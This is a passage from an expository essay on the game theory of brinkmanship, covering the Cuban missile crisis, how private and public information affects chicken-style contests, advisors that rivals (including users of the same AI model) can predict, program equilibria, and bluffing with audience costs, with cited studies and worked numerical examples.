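In the second contest, the cautious response lowers the more resolved defender's payoff by 0.1, and the bold one lowers it by 0.4. For the less resolved defender, the reductions are 0.45 and 0.5, so once it has decided to respond, it might as well be bold. A rival who took a bold response as a sign of resolve would get this case backwards. The numbers are illustrative, and Kenkel and Schram say that more resolved defenders may be more or less willing to fight at lower levels, depending on the case.

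Powell came to share part of this concern. He observes in a later paper that the balance of military strength plays almost no part in standard accounts of brinkmanship, though leaders in some crises seem to have had to trade military power against risk. When he adds that trade-off to his model, the challenger uses less military power the more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve.

### The Cuban missile crisis

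The standard test case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine on Cuba, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually agreed to remove Soviet missiles from the island. According to the brinkmanship account, the quarantine worked because it created a risk that someone would start shooting.

Several things happened that neither leader had ordered. Pauly and McDermott list three kinds of event:

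- a confused American pilot flew a U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace;
- Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission;
- American warning systems produced several false reports of missiles.

These events are good evidence that the danger was partly outside the leaders' control, as the theory requires. They are weaker evidence about why Khrushchev gave way. Pauly and McDermott give the usual explanation, that he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk of escalation. But if the main sign of his lower tolerance is that he yielded, the theory would have fit this case whichever leader had backed down. A proper test would need a measure of each leader's resolve from before the crisis.

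Dixit and colleagues modelled the crisis as a game of chicken played over time, with parameters based on historical accounts. They conclude that both sides lost control of the risk, and that the probability of nuclear war rose as high as 60% during the thirteen days. Under the running payoffs, a player would knowingly accept a 60% risk only if the crash were no more than about 2.3 times as bad as yielding. Both leaders presumably thought nuclear war was more than 2.3 times as bad as a humiliation over Cuba, so if the estimate is right, they were running a much larger risk than they would have chosen.

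The 60% comes from the model's parameters, so a reader who doubts them has no reason to accept it. But it points to a weakness in the idea of a carefully chosen risk. A player who means to create a 5% danger cannot measure it, and the rival's actions add to it. Dixit and colleagues revised the paper in 2023 to draw present-day warnings from the crisis, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and talk of conflict between the United States and China.

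### Do leaders really lose control?

Powell himself questioned the threat that leaves something to chance. After an accident, somebody still has to decide to launch the missiles. A rational leader who expects massive retaliation will not launch them, so the accident is not really dangerous, and a rival has no reason to fear it.

Pauly and McDermott suggest that leaders may not be rational in a crisis. A leader who has just lost a pilot may be angry or humiliated, may misread an accident as an attack, or may have to respond to a subordinate's actions. They argue that people differ greatly in risk tolerance and self-control, and that no leader can be sure how the other will react. This uncertainty is enough to create the risk that brinkmanship needs, even if the leaders never lose control of their weapons. Pauly and McDermott distinguish this from the "madman theory", in which a leader gains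 by seeming irrational.

This rescues the theory but makes it less precise. The critical risk is a calculation, and leaders as Pauly and McDermott describe them may be too frightened or angry to act on it. The same accident may also be much more dangerous under one leader than another, so p depends on who is in office as well as on the state of the weapons. In a roundtable on the article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues 2023, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*), Marika Landau-Wells argued that Schelling's picture of human psychology was too flimsy to be worth repairing. Pauly and McDermott conceded that they may have limited themselves by arguing on his terms, though they thought the simplicity of his picture might also explain its lasting influence.

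In his introduction to the roundtable, Jacques Hymans recalls that the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the crisis of July 1914 and found little evidence that leaders had lost control of events. Many strategists had taken the outbreak of the First World War as proof that this can happen. In Trachtenberg's view, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, chose to give up control and let events take their course. Trachtenberg also complained that the theory of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on this one episode, and that talk of impersonal forces gives politicians an excuse for their own choices.

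Other scholars dispute Trachtenberg's reading of 1914. But even if he is right, leaders need not be helpless for brinkmanship to work. Each side must believe that the other might fail to stop in time, and a chancellor who gives up and lets events run may do just that. Cuba is better evidence than 1914 for the narrower claim that leaders can lose control of particular incidents, since Moscow did not authorise the shooting down of the U-2. The historians' argument does, however, rule out treating the slide from incident to war as automatic. After the plane was lost, Kennedy still had to choose a response, and he did not choose war.

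Joshua Rovner raises the most damaging objection in the roundtable when he suggests that these threats may neither give leverage nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott agree in principle that such threats may well be ineffective, but think the net effect is still unclear. Janice Gross Stein points to a different approach in the war in Ukraine. The United States responded to President Putin's nuclear threats by warning that it would answer the use of a tactical nuclear weapon with a severe conventional attack, rather than giving in or threatening a nuclear response.

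Pauly and McDermott admit that Schelling did not advise leaders to advertise their restraint, but restraint seems to have brought some stability. They suggest that Russia may have been bad at leaving things to chance, that pragmatists may be better at chicken than theorists think, or that everyone may have been lucky. It is hard to tell from this case which explanation is right, because a gamble with a 2% chance of disaster will usually end without one.

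## Does honest private advice weaken the player who receives it?

True advice cannot weaken a player on average if the rival knows nothing about it. The rival behaves as it would have anyway, and the player can always ignore the advice. Suppose a player with L = 10 thinks its rival is equally likely to hold firm 5% of the time or 20% of the time. The average, 12.5%, is above the player's critical risk of 10%, so it yields, with an expected payoff of −0.125. If an advisor tells it which figure is right, the player holds firm at 5% and yields at 20%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.125.

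But rivals usually know something about each other's advisors. A government knows that other governments have analysts and spies, even if it never sees their reports, and it may behave differently because of them. Whether this hurts the government with the advisors depends largely on what the advisors know about, because knowledge of that government's own stakes has quite different effects from knowledge of the rival's next move.

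### Knowing what the prize is worth

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a brinkmanship contest like the one in the previous section and ask what happens when each side can estimate more accurately what winning would be worth to it. They scale the payoffs differently. Both sides get 0 in a crash. Otherwise the side that yields gets 1 and the other gets 1 + θ, where θ is the benefit of winning. Each side has a private estimate of its own θ, and both know how likely each possible estimate is.

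With the running example's payoffs and L = 10, a player gains 2 by winning instead of yielding and loses 9 by crashing instead of yielding, so θ is 2/9. A larger L makes θ smaller.

A side benefits from holding out a little longer if θ times the chance that the rival yields in that time is greater than the chance of a crash. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows its own. In equilibrium, a side with θ = 0.2 plans to yield once the accumulated risk of a crash reaches about 2%, a side with θ = 0.5 at about 18%, and a side with θ = 0.8 at about 55%. Unless a crash comes first, the side with less to gain gives way. As in Nalebuff's earlier model, the speed at which the danger builds up makes no difference.

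Now suppose each side knows only the average value of θ, which is μ. As in the earlier contest between equals, each yields just often enough to keep the other waiting, at 1/μ times the rate at which crashes occur. The chance that somebody yields before a crash, which Sorokin and Winter call the probability of peace, is therefore 2/(2 + μ). When μ = 2/9, the probability of peace is 90%, so the chance of a crash is 10%, the same as between two equally cautious players with L = 10.

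The table compares this case with one in which each side knows its own θ exactly. The peace figures are Sorokin and Winter's, and the payoffs follow from their formulas.

| Range of θ | Peace, no information | Peace, full information | Each side's payoff, no information | Each side's payoff, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 | 1 | 1.29 |
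| 0 to 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 | 1 | 2.10 |

Without information, each side gets on average only what it would have got by yielding at the start. Information improves both peace and payoffs, most of all when the stakes are large. Sorokin and Winter prove this for any improvement in both sides' information that leaves the average estimate unchanged, provided the two sides start alike and their benefits are independent. Because games like this can have several equilibria, Sorokin and Winter use the one that remains when each side has a tiny chance of never yielding.

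A side yields sooner if it learns the prize is worth little and holds out longer if it learns the prize is worth a lot. The early exits matter more, because one side's yielding is enough to end the contest. The proof also has to account for each side adjusting to the other's new behaviour. Payoffs also rise because, when there is no crash, the side that values the prize more wins it.

Information does not make the players more cautious on average. In the first row of the table, each side plans on average to bear an accumulated crash hazard of 0.5, whether or not it is informed (for small values, the hazard is roughly the probability of a crash). But information lowers the average hazard planned by whichever player would yield first, from 0.25 to about 0.17.

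Higher stakes, by contrast, make peace less likely. Suppose θ still lies between 0 and 1, but high values become more likely and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With both sides fully informed, the chance of peace falls from 87.3% to 80.5%. Each side's expected payoff falls from 1.15 to 1.12, although both now have more to gain from winning. So a crash becomes more likely if advisors convince two governments that a disputed island matters more than they had thought, but less likely if the advisors find out what the island is really worth to each government, which may be more or less than it had thought.

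### When only one side learns

Sorokin and Winter find that if two governments start alike and only one learns slightly more from its advisors, peace still becomes more likely, but by half as much as when both learn slightly more.

If the two sides start out unequally informed, a crash can become more likely when one of them learns more. In Sorokin and Winter's example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 for both sides. B knows its own θ exactly, while A's information is so poor that its estimate is nearly always close to 0.5. A hardly ever has a high estimate and B often does, so A gives way almost at once and the probability of peace is 99.9987%. If A then learns its own θ exactly, that probability drops to 87.3%. At some points between ignorance and full knowledge, even a tiny improvement in A's information makes peace less likely.

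Sorokin and Winter make no general claim about payoffs when only one side learns, but we can calculate them for this example. When A doesn't know its θ, it gets about 1, because it nearly always yields immediately, and B gets about 1.5. Once A knows its θ, each side expects 1.15. Private advice makes a crash far more likely here, but it strengthens A and hurts B.

Sorokin and Winter found no case in a numerical search where a large improvement in one side's information, from an equal start, reduces peace, but they have not proved that none exists. They make no claim about prizes whose value to the two sides is linked. If two countries want the same oil field and neither knows how much oil it holds, each country's estimate is also evidence about what the field is worth to the other. They compare better-informed and worse-informed worlds but do not cover news that arrives during a crisis, when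 a government expecting a better report next week might hold out until it comes. They do not test the theory on real crises.

### When the size of the crash is uncertain

An advisor to a cautious government often reports on how bad a war would be, which the theorem does not cover. θ is the gain from winning divided by the extra loss from crashing. Better information about the gain does not change the average θ, but better information about the loss raises it. With a gain of 2 and an expected loss of 9, θ is 0.22. If the advisor reveals whether the loss is 5 or 13, each equally likely, θ becomes 0.40 or 0.15, which averages 0.28. The information spreads out the values of θ, which favours peace, but it also raises their average, which has the same effect as higher stakes.

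Either effect can be stronger. The table applies Sorokin and Winter's formulas to the running payoffs. Each side's L averages 10, and each side learns only its own L.

| What each side learns about its own L | Chance of a crash | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | −1 |
| It is 6 or 14, with equal probability | 9% | −0.71 |
| It is 2 or 18, with equal probability | 16% | −0.55 |

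In the last row, a side that learns a crash would be only twice as bad as yielding becomes willing to run large risks, and two such sides often crash. Even so, both sides expect to do better than when they knew nothing. A side that gets the frightening news that its L is 14 or 18 still expects −1, as it did before. In these examples, honest private advice does not hurt a frightened player, and it helps a player who turns out to have less to fear.

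### When the rival knows what the player will know

Advice about the rival's move is more dangerous to receive. Suppose A and B both have L = 10 and are in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, where each holds firm 10% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1. A's intelligence service then finds a way to learn B's move before A has to choose.

If B does not suspect that A will learn its move, A yields in the 10% of cases where B holds firm and holds firm in the other 90%, for an expected payoff of 0.8. If B knows, it holds firm, and A yields and gets −1. The intelligence raises A's expected payoff by 0.9 if B is unaware of it and lowers that payoff by 0.9 if B knows.

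A would like to promise to ignore the report, but B has no reason to believe it, because once A knows that B is holding firm, yielding is better for A. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem for two companies choosing how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first makes 6 units, and the second does best by making 3, which earns it only 9. The second company would do better not to see the first's choice, provided it could prove that it hadn't.

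Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, call the general case a "paradox of omniscience". In six types of two-player, two-move game, including chicken, a player who can predict its opponent perfectly does worse than the opponent. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, notes that the opponent must also know that the player can do this. But the predictions need not be perfect. If A always acts on its prediction and L = 10, B does better by holding firm as long as A's predictions are right more than about 83% of the time.

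A player may receive advice with or without its opponent's knowledge. *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information* (Teneketzis and Castanon, 1987) calls information secret if the opponent doesn't know the player has it, and private if both players know that one of them has it. The paper analyses a game, different from chicken, in which the players disagree about the odds without realising it. With payoffs of 10, 7, 5 and 0, which can satisfy the paper's conditions, one player gains 2.5 by learning the truth in secret. If the opponent knows that the player has learned it, the player loses 0.5, because the opponent switches to a different move.

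### Did the information do the harm?

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the conclusion that information can hurt the player who gets it. The usual argument compares the equilibria of two different games, one in which A is ignorant and one in which A is informed and B knows it. Neyman argues that both situations should be part of a single larger game, and he proves that in such a game a player is never worse off when only that player's information improves.

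In the chicken example, the larger game could start with a chance event that decides whether A receives the report, with B knowing only the odds. B then has to behave the same way in both cases. If the odds are even, for example, there is still a mixed equilibrium in which B holds firm 10% of the time, and A's expected payoff is 0.8 with the report and −0.1 without it.

However, once B thinks the report is more than about 82% likely to reach A, B does best to hold firm whatever an uninformed A would do, and A gets −1 with or without the report. A government known for its good intelligence service can therefore lose because of that reputation, even though no individual report harms it. Neyman is right that the loss comes from B's beliefs, but a government that cannot change those beliefs still suffers the loss.

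In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) reach a similar view, using examples to show that extra information can help every player, only the one who receives it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody. They conclude that what matters is "interactive knowledge", meaning what the players know about each other's knowledge.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) shows that more information benefits everyone if, with that information, one combination of payoffs is best for all the players at once. It also proves that if the possible payoffs include no such combination, there is a game with those same possible payoffs in which some player would prefer less information. Chicken has no outcome that is best for both players, so the first result does not cover it.

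An advisor can also use information to steer the game. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) studies a "maven", who knows something relevant to the players but does not play. The paper characterises the outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. In the chicken example, an honest advisor can hand B the victory without saying anything false, by announcing that it will always tell A what B has chosen.

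### More accurate or more afraid

An advisor can improve a principal's estimate of L without making the principal more afraid on average. A principal who expects advice to move the estimate in a particular direction should already have revised it. If every report raises the estimate, either the principal had been underestimating how bad a crash would be or the advisor is exaggerating.

Correcting an underestimate of L helps the player who made it. The principal in the earlier example acted as if L were 3 until it read the casualty estimates, which led it to yield and avoid a bad gamble.

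Suppose an advisor who dreads war overstates the casualties until a principal whose L is really 10 acts as if it were 100. The principal will no longer accept any risk above about 2%. Suppose also that the rival is holding firm, and that the next step in the crisis carries a 5% risk of a crash and otherwise makes the rival yield. The step is worth 0.45 by the principal's true payoffs, but the principal yields and gets −1. The exaggeration lowers its expected payoff by 1.45, even if the rival never learns of the advice.

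## What changes when the rival hears the advice or can predict it?

Suppose a reckless government can prove that it is reckless, for example by letting inspectors see that its leaders would be safe in any war. It will want to do so, because a cautious rival will then yield. But if every reckless government offers proof, the rival can infer that a government offering none is cautious, and can hold firm against it.

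Economists call this process unravelling, and first worked it out for sellers who know more than their customers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples who may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he labels a box as having at least six apples, buyers conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose the true number.

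The same reasoning applies to L. Suppose a government's L is equally likely to be 2, 4, 8 or 16, and the government can prove the true figure at no cost. Its rival pushes harder when it believes L is larger. If no government offers proof, the rival assumes the average, 7.5, so governments at 2 and 4 would rather prove their figures. The rival then knows that a silent government is at 8 or 16, which averages 12, so a government at 8 offers proof too. Only a government at 16 has no reason to offer proof, so the rival can infer from silence that L is 16.

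A rival who assumes that anything withheld must be very unfavourable shows what Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls "extreme skepticism". In his model this leads to full disclosure if communication costs nothing and the listener can detect that something is missing. Both conditions are hard to meet in a military crisis, and so is the requirement that the rival can verify what is disclosed. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world at treating ulcers. A leader's willingness to risk war is more like the boast, although a rival can check some things that affect it, such as shelters and stockpiles.

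Honest advice can make silence more revealing. Grossman's buyers can draw conclusions from a seller's silence because they know he has counted the apples. A government that has never studied what a war would cost has an innocent reason for saying nothing, but it loses that excuse once its rival knows that a competent advisor has reported. If the government could show the report, or an authenticated record of its conversations with an AI model, the rival can ask to see it and draw conclusions from a refusal.

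### Claims that nobody can check

Without proof, a claim to be reckless is cheap talk, meaning that it carries no penalty and doesn't commit the player to anything. If B believed such claims and yielded, a cautious A would make them too, since it would get +1 by holding firm. Every type of A therefore claims to be reckless, and B learns nothing from the claim. B also learns nothing from silence, because even a reckless player could not have proved that it was reckless. A cautious player may therefore be safer when players cannot prove recklessness.

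Appeals for peace have the same weakness. Baliga and Sjöström point out that every type of player wants its opponent to be peaceful, so a proposal that both sides back down reveals nothing about the proposer's intentions.

Talk between the two sides can still help in a stag hunt, as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in a model of arms races. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that communication made people less likely to choose the strategies that lead to an arms race. This held even when the theory predicted that both sides would arm without communication.

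### A third party who speaks in public

Someone other than the government may know how much it fears a crash and say so in public. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds such a person to a game in which the players' costs are private information. The entries are one player's payoffs.

| | Rival yields | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 0 | −d |
| **Player holds firm** | μ − c | −c |

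Here c is the player's own cost of aggression, d is the loss from yielding to a firm rival, and μ is the benefit of being firm when the rival is not. The running game with L = 10 has d = 1, c = 10 and μ = 11. If the rival holds firm with probability q, the gain from holding firm rather than yielding is μ − c − (μ − d)q. Moves are strategic substitutes when μ is larger than d.

As before, each side holds firm if its cost is below some cutoff. Suppose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, d is 0.3 and μ is 0.7. A player whose cost is below 0.3 always holds firm, and one whose cost is above 0.7 always yields. For the players in between, the only consistent cutoff is 0.5. If each side holds firm half the time, a player with cost c gains 0.7 − c − 0.2 from holding firm, which is positive only when c is below 0.5. Both sides hold firm at once 25% of the time.

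The game now includes a pacifist in country A who knows A's cost but not B's. The pacifist's only action is to send a public message before the two sides move. Everybody knows that the pacifist wants A to yield whatever B does, and would also prefer B to yield.

Suppose A's cost is 0.45. Without the pacifist, A would hold firm, because its average payoff is −0.10 from holding firm and −0.15 from yielding. The pacifist then announces that A will back down. B believes this and holds firm unless its own cost is above 0.7, so A now faces a 70% chance of a firm rival. A's average payoff is now −0.24 from holding firm and −0.21 from yielding, so A yields. The announcement has come true because B believed it, and A is 0.11 worse off.

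A already knew its own cost, so the announcement told A nothing about itself. All of the harm comes from B's hearing it.

B has reason to believe the pacifist's announcement because the pacifist doesn't always make it. The announcement makes B firmer, which the pacifist dislikes, so it is worth making only if it changes A's move. If A's cost is below 0.42, A will hold firm anyway, and if it is above about 0.49, A will yield without any announcement. The pacifist therefore makes the announcement only when A's cost is between those figures, which happens about 7% of the time.

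The pacifist's silence also hurts A. When B hears nothing, it can rule out that A's cost is between 0.42 and 0.49, a range in which A would have held firm without a pacifist. The chance that a silent A will hold firm is therefore 42 in 93, or about 45%, instead of 50%. B responds by holding firm 52% of the time. The table shows the overall effect.

| | No third party | With a pacifist in A |
|---|---|---|
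| Both yield | 25% | 27% |
| Only A holds firm | 25% | 20% |
| Only B holds firm | 25% | 31% |
| Both hold firm | 25% | 22% |
| A's expected payoff | −0.025 | −0.041 |
| B's expected payoff | −0.025 | +0.017 |

A crash becomes less likely, and B gains more than A loses. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of A is worse off, and every type of B better off, than without communication. The pacifist makes one side softer and the other harder, and either effect could be larger, so they do not claim that the pacifist always makes peace more likely.

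Their example of such a pacifist is the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which they say Russell formed during the Cold War. It proposed that its own side disarm even if that meant giving in to communism. In the model, a government would ban peace rallies if it could. The pacifist's announcement is true, so it isn't dishonest advice in the ordinary sense, but an advisor who judged by A's own payoffs would not make it.

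### Why a public hawk has no influence in chicken

Suppose the third party in A is instead a provocateur, who wants A to hold firm and B to yield. Any message that made B firmer would make A softer, and the provocateur wants neither. So the provocateur sends whatever message makes B softest, whether A is timid or fierce, and B ignores it because it reveals nothing about A.

In a stag hunt, unlike in chicken, the provocateur has influence and the pacifist does not. The pacifist has none because they would always send the message that calms both sides. A provocateur can frighten B into holding firm, which frightens A as well. If d is 0.7 and μ is 0.3, each side again holds firm half the time when nobody speaks. With a provocateur, by the same method as before, A holds firm 58% of the time, and the chance that both sides hold firm rises from 25% to 31%. Every type on both sides is worse off,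 even those who agree with the provocateur.

Baliga and Sjöström think some attacks by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service fit this pattern. They read the attacks as moderately good news about Pakistan's political leaders, since nobody needs to provoke a government that will fight anyway. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), a popular account of the research, quotes Baliga as saying that "dovish extremist action cannot work". That is correct for stag hunts, but their paper proves the opposite for chicken.

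Leaders are often unsure which of the two games they are in. Baliga and Sjöström show that the pacifist keeps some influence if B is likely enough to see the game as chicken. A small chance that B will respond to a peace rally by becoming more peaceful gives the pacifist an even better reason to hold one. If that chance is too large, the effect disappears, because A would no longer expect B to stand firm and would have no reason to back down.

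### What people do with public messages

In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) tested the theory with 200 participants in Mexico City. Each player could be aggressive or peaceful and had a private cost of aggression between 0 and 95 points. Two peaceful players got 95 points each, and a peaceful player facing an aggressive one got 10. An aggressive player got 95 points minus the cost, plus 10 if the other player was peaceful. In some groups, a third participant saw one player's cost and sent both players a public message, "aggressive" or "peaceful" (under neutral labels). The third participant was either a peacemaker, who earned most if both players were peaceful, or a provocateur, who wanted the player whose cost they saw to be aggressive and the other to be peaceful.

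According to the theory, a peacemaker should have no effect. A provocateur should send the aggressive message when the cost is in a middle range, or about 11% of the time. It should also make both players more aggressive even when it doesn't send the message.

None of this happened. Provocateurs sent the aggressive message about half the time, and neither they nor the peacemakers adjusted their messages to the cost they had seen. Yet players became more aggressive after an aggressive message and less aggressive after a peaceful one. They chose aggression 36% of the time with no third party, 34% with a provocateur and 19% with a peacemaker. Their response to a peaceful message did not depend significantly on who had sent it.

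Evdokimov and Garfagnini conclude that the messages acted as focal points, Schelling's term for an outcome people settle on because it stands out and each expects the other to choose it. Among participants who had already played 13 rounds without a third party, a peacemaker's messages no longer made a significant difference, but a provocateur's still did.

The experiment provides little evidence about chicken because its moves are strategic complements. At about four-fifths of the possible costs, a player wants to match the other's move. If such a player expects the other to obey a peaceful message, obeying is also the best reply. In chicken, a cautious player who expects the other to obey should hold firm and take the prize. Khan ran a second test of provocation, again in a stag hunt. More players chose aggression in some of the treatments with a recommendation, but none of the differences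 were statistically significant.

In McAdams's hawk-dove game (*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*), messages that highlighted one equilibrium tended to produce it, even when a mechanical device chose the message at random in front of the players. Messages from another participant also worked, but they worked better than the random device only when that participant had earned the role on merit.

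If a respected advisor publicly recommends that A yield, B may hold firm because the recommendation has made A's yielding the obvious outcome, even if B learns nothing about how much A fears a crash. A public recommendation that A hold firm could help A in the same way. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, the danger arises only if B learns something about A's payoffs.

### An advisor the rival can predict

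A rival can know what an advisor recommends without hearing the advice. If governments A and B use the same AI model, B can describe A's situation to the model and ask what A should do.

B's knowledge of A limits what B can learn from the model. If A's L depends on something B doesn't know, such as the state of A's shelters, B learns that the model recommends yielding above some level of L, but not whether A is above it. However, A may have got its estimate of L by asking the model how many people a war would kill, and B can ask the same question and get much the same answer. B then knows roughly what frightening estimate A heard in private, and if A is cautious, it may lose the advantage it had while B doubted its caution. A may not be able to avoid this by not asking, because B will probably assume that it asked.

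When B can predict the recommendation itself, the result depends on whether A can ask again. Suppose both players have L = 10 and A always does what its advisor recommends.

If A must ask before B moves and cannot ask again, B will yield when it predicts that the advisor recommended firmness and hold firm when it predicts that the advisor recommended yielding. An honest advisor who knows this recommends firmness, since A then gets +1 instead of −1. A therefore benefits from having a predictable advisor. This works only if B's predictions are right more than about 83% of the time, the same threshold as when A made the predictions.

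If A can ask the advisor again after seeing B's move, it is in the same position as the government whose rival knew about its intelligence service. An honest advisor will tell A to yield if B holds firm, so B holds firm and A gets −1. Predictable advice therefore hurts A when the advice changes with B's move, and helps A when the advice is fixed and B has to adapt.

Both sides may also ask the same model and describe identical positions. If the model tells both to hold firm, they crash. If it tells both to yield, either could get +1 instead of 0 by holding firm. The only recommendation that neither side has a reason to ignore is to hold firm with a probability of 10%, as in the mixed equilibrium. That requires each side to draw its own random number. If both copies of the model use the same random number, the players crash 10% of the time instead of 1%, and each player's expected payoff is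 −1 instead of −0.1.

### Programs that read each other

The two sides can predict each other even better if each hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other program's code before choosing a move. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the stable outcomes of such games "program equilibria."

A player could use a program that yields if the rival's program is identical to itself and otherwise holds firm. If both players use it, both yield and each gets 0. A player who switches to any other program will face a firm rival and get at most −1, so neither has a reason to switch. Both yielding is an equilibrium here, though not in ordinary chicken, because each player's choice to yield depends on the other's program.

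This program is also dangerous, because if a stray comment or a different version number makes two copies differ, both hold firm and crash. A gentler program, which yields to an identical program and otherwise holds firm only 10% of the time, is still enough to deter switching. A player who switches to another program expects −0.1 whatever it does, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both yield. If the copies fail to recognise each other, each player expects to lose 0.1 instead of 10.

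Readable code does not determine who yields, though. Suppose B's program always holds firm, and A's program reads B's and chooses the best reply. A then yields, and neither player can gain by changing its program. A government that can overrule its program after the rival has read it is in much the same position as one that can consult its advisor again, because the rival will predict that the government will back down.

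Mutual transparency is most useful to two reckless players. If each has L = 0.5, they would otherwise crash and get −0.5 each. If both use a program that yields only to identical programs, each gets 0, and a player who switched programs would get −0.5 at best. This works without making either player more afraid of the crash.

But the players may not know each other's L, and a cautious player has good reason not to reveal its own while the rival's stays hidden. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extend program equilibrium to this problem by letting players commit to disclosing private information only if the other side does too. A cautious player would then never be the only one exposed. Two players who both turned out to be cautious, or both reckless, could yield to each other. A cautious player who met a reckless one would still have to yield.

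Making disclosure conditional does not fully protect a player who would rather reveal nothing. Reckless players have reason to accept such an exchange, because proof of recklessness makes cautious rivals yield and lets reckless players avoid crashing into one another. If they all accept, the rival will take a refusal as a sign of caution, just as Grossman's buyers take a missing label to mean the box is empty.

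## Can a cautious player gain by appearing reckless?

Claiming to be reckless persuades nobody, because a cautious player would make the same claim. An action may be more convincing. Suppose A can display recklessness, for example by issuing an ultimatum or putting bombers on alert. B sees the display and either holds firm or yields. A then sees B's move and can still swerve. If A is cautious, it will swerve when B holds firm, so its display is a bluff, and A gains from it only if B is fooled.

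### A display that costs every type the same

A military parade costs a cautious government as much as a reckless one. If B disbelieves the display and holds firm, a cautious A yields and gets −1. If B believes it and yields, A gets +1, so being believed is worth 2 to a cautious A. A reckless A would rather crash than yield, so it gets −L from the crash if B holds firm and +1 if B yields. Being believed is therefore worth 1 + L to a reckless A, which is less than 2 because its L is below 1.

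The cautious player therefore has more to gain from being believed than the reckless player does, and will pay for any display that a reckless player would pay for. Suppose the reckless player's L is 0.5. If a parade costs 1, both types would hold one if it worked, so B learns nothing from it. If it costs 1.75, only a cautious player would hold one, so B should infer that the player is cautious.

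### A display that costs only those who back down

A leader who publicly draws a line and then retreats from it may lose an election or the trust of allies. Political scientists call this an audience cost. A leader who never retreats avoids this loss, so a reckless player who draws a line is less likely to suffer it than a cautious one.

Suppose A is reckless with probability 5%, B's loss from a crash, L, is 10, and backing down after a display lowers A's payoff by an extra 1. If displays were impossible, B would hold firm, because it would get +1 against a cautious A and −10 against a reckless one, an average of 0.45. A cautious A would yield and get −1, and a reckless A would crash, so the probability of a crash would be 5%.

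When displays are possible, every reckless A makes one. If no cautious A did, B would yield to every display, and then every cautious A would want to make one. If they all did, B would learn nothing and hold firm. In equilibrium, some of the cautious players bluff, and B sometimes believes them:

- B must be indifferent after seeing a display. Yielding gives it −1, while holding firm gives it −10 against a reckless A and +1 against a bluffer. These are equal when the chance that A is reckless is 2/11, or about 18%, the same critical risk as in brinkmanship.
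- A cautious A must be indifferent about bluffing. If it makes no display, B knows it is cautious and holds firm, so it gets −1. If it bluffs, it gets +1 when B yields and −2 when B holds firm. These are equal when B yields to one display in three.

For reckless players to make up 18% of those who display, 27.5% of all players must display. Reckless players who display are 5% of all players, so cautious players who display must be the other 22.5%, which is about 24% of all cautious players.

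A crash now happens only if A is reckless and B holds firm, which has a probability of 5% × 2/3, or 3.3%. Yet the expected payoff is still −1 for cautious players and 0.45 for B. Only the reckless players benefit, because they now win a third of the time instead of always crashing. If their L is 0.5, their expected payoff rises from −0.5 to 0.

So an honest advisor to a cautious A has no general reason to recommend bluffing. It should recommend a bluff if it has evidence that this particular B gives way to more than a third of displays, and advise against one if B gives way less often.

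The table shows what happens as backing down becomes more expensive. The cautious A has L = 10.

| Extra cost of backing down | Displays to which B yields | Chance of a crash | Cautious A's payoff | Reckless A's payoff (L = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5% | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3% | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 67% | 1.7% | −1 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 1% | −1 | +0.7 |
| more than 9 | all | 0% | +1 | +1 |

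A cautious player gains nothing by appearing reckless until the penalty for backing down exceeds 9. Beyond that, backing down is worse than crashing, so the player would no longer do it. The display is then a commitment rather than a bluff, like discarding the steering wheel.

An exception is a cautious player who loses less by backing down than B supposes, such as a leader whose public is more forgiving than B thinks. Suppose a tenth of all As control their own press and lose nothing extra by backing down, while the other cautious players still lose 1, and B cannot tell them apart. B still yields to a third of displays. The players who control their press can bluff every time and expect −0.33, which is 0.67 better than admitting their caution.

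If reckless players are common, cautious ones may be able to win without bluffing. When 25% of As are reckless, B would yield even if displays of recklessness were impossible. But when displays are possible, B may take the absence of one as proof of caution, so a cautious A has to appear reckless just to get the same result.

### Reputation over many encounters

A bluff can be more valuable to a player who will face other rivals later. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed this in 1982 with a model of a chain store that faces a series of small competitors, and their reasoning also applies to the running payoffs.

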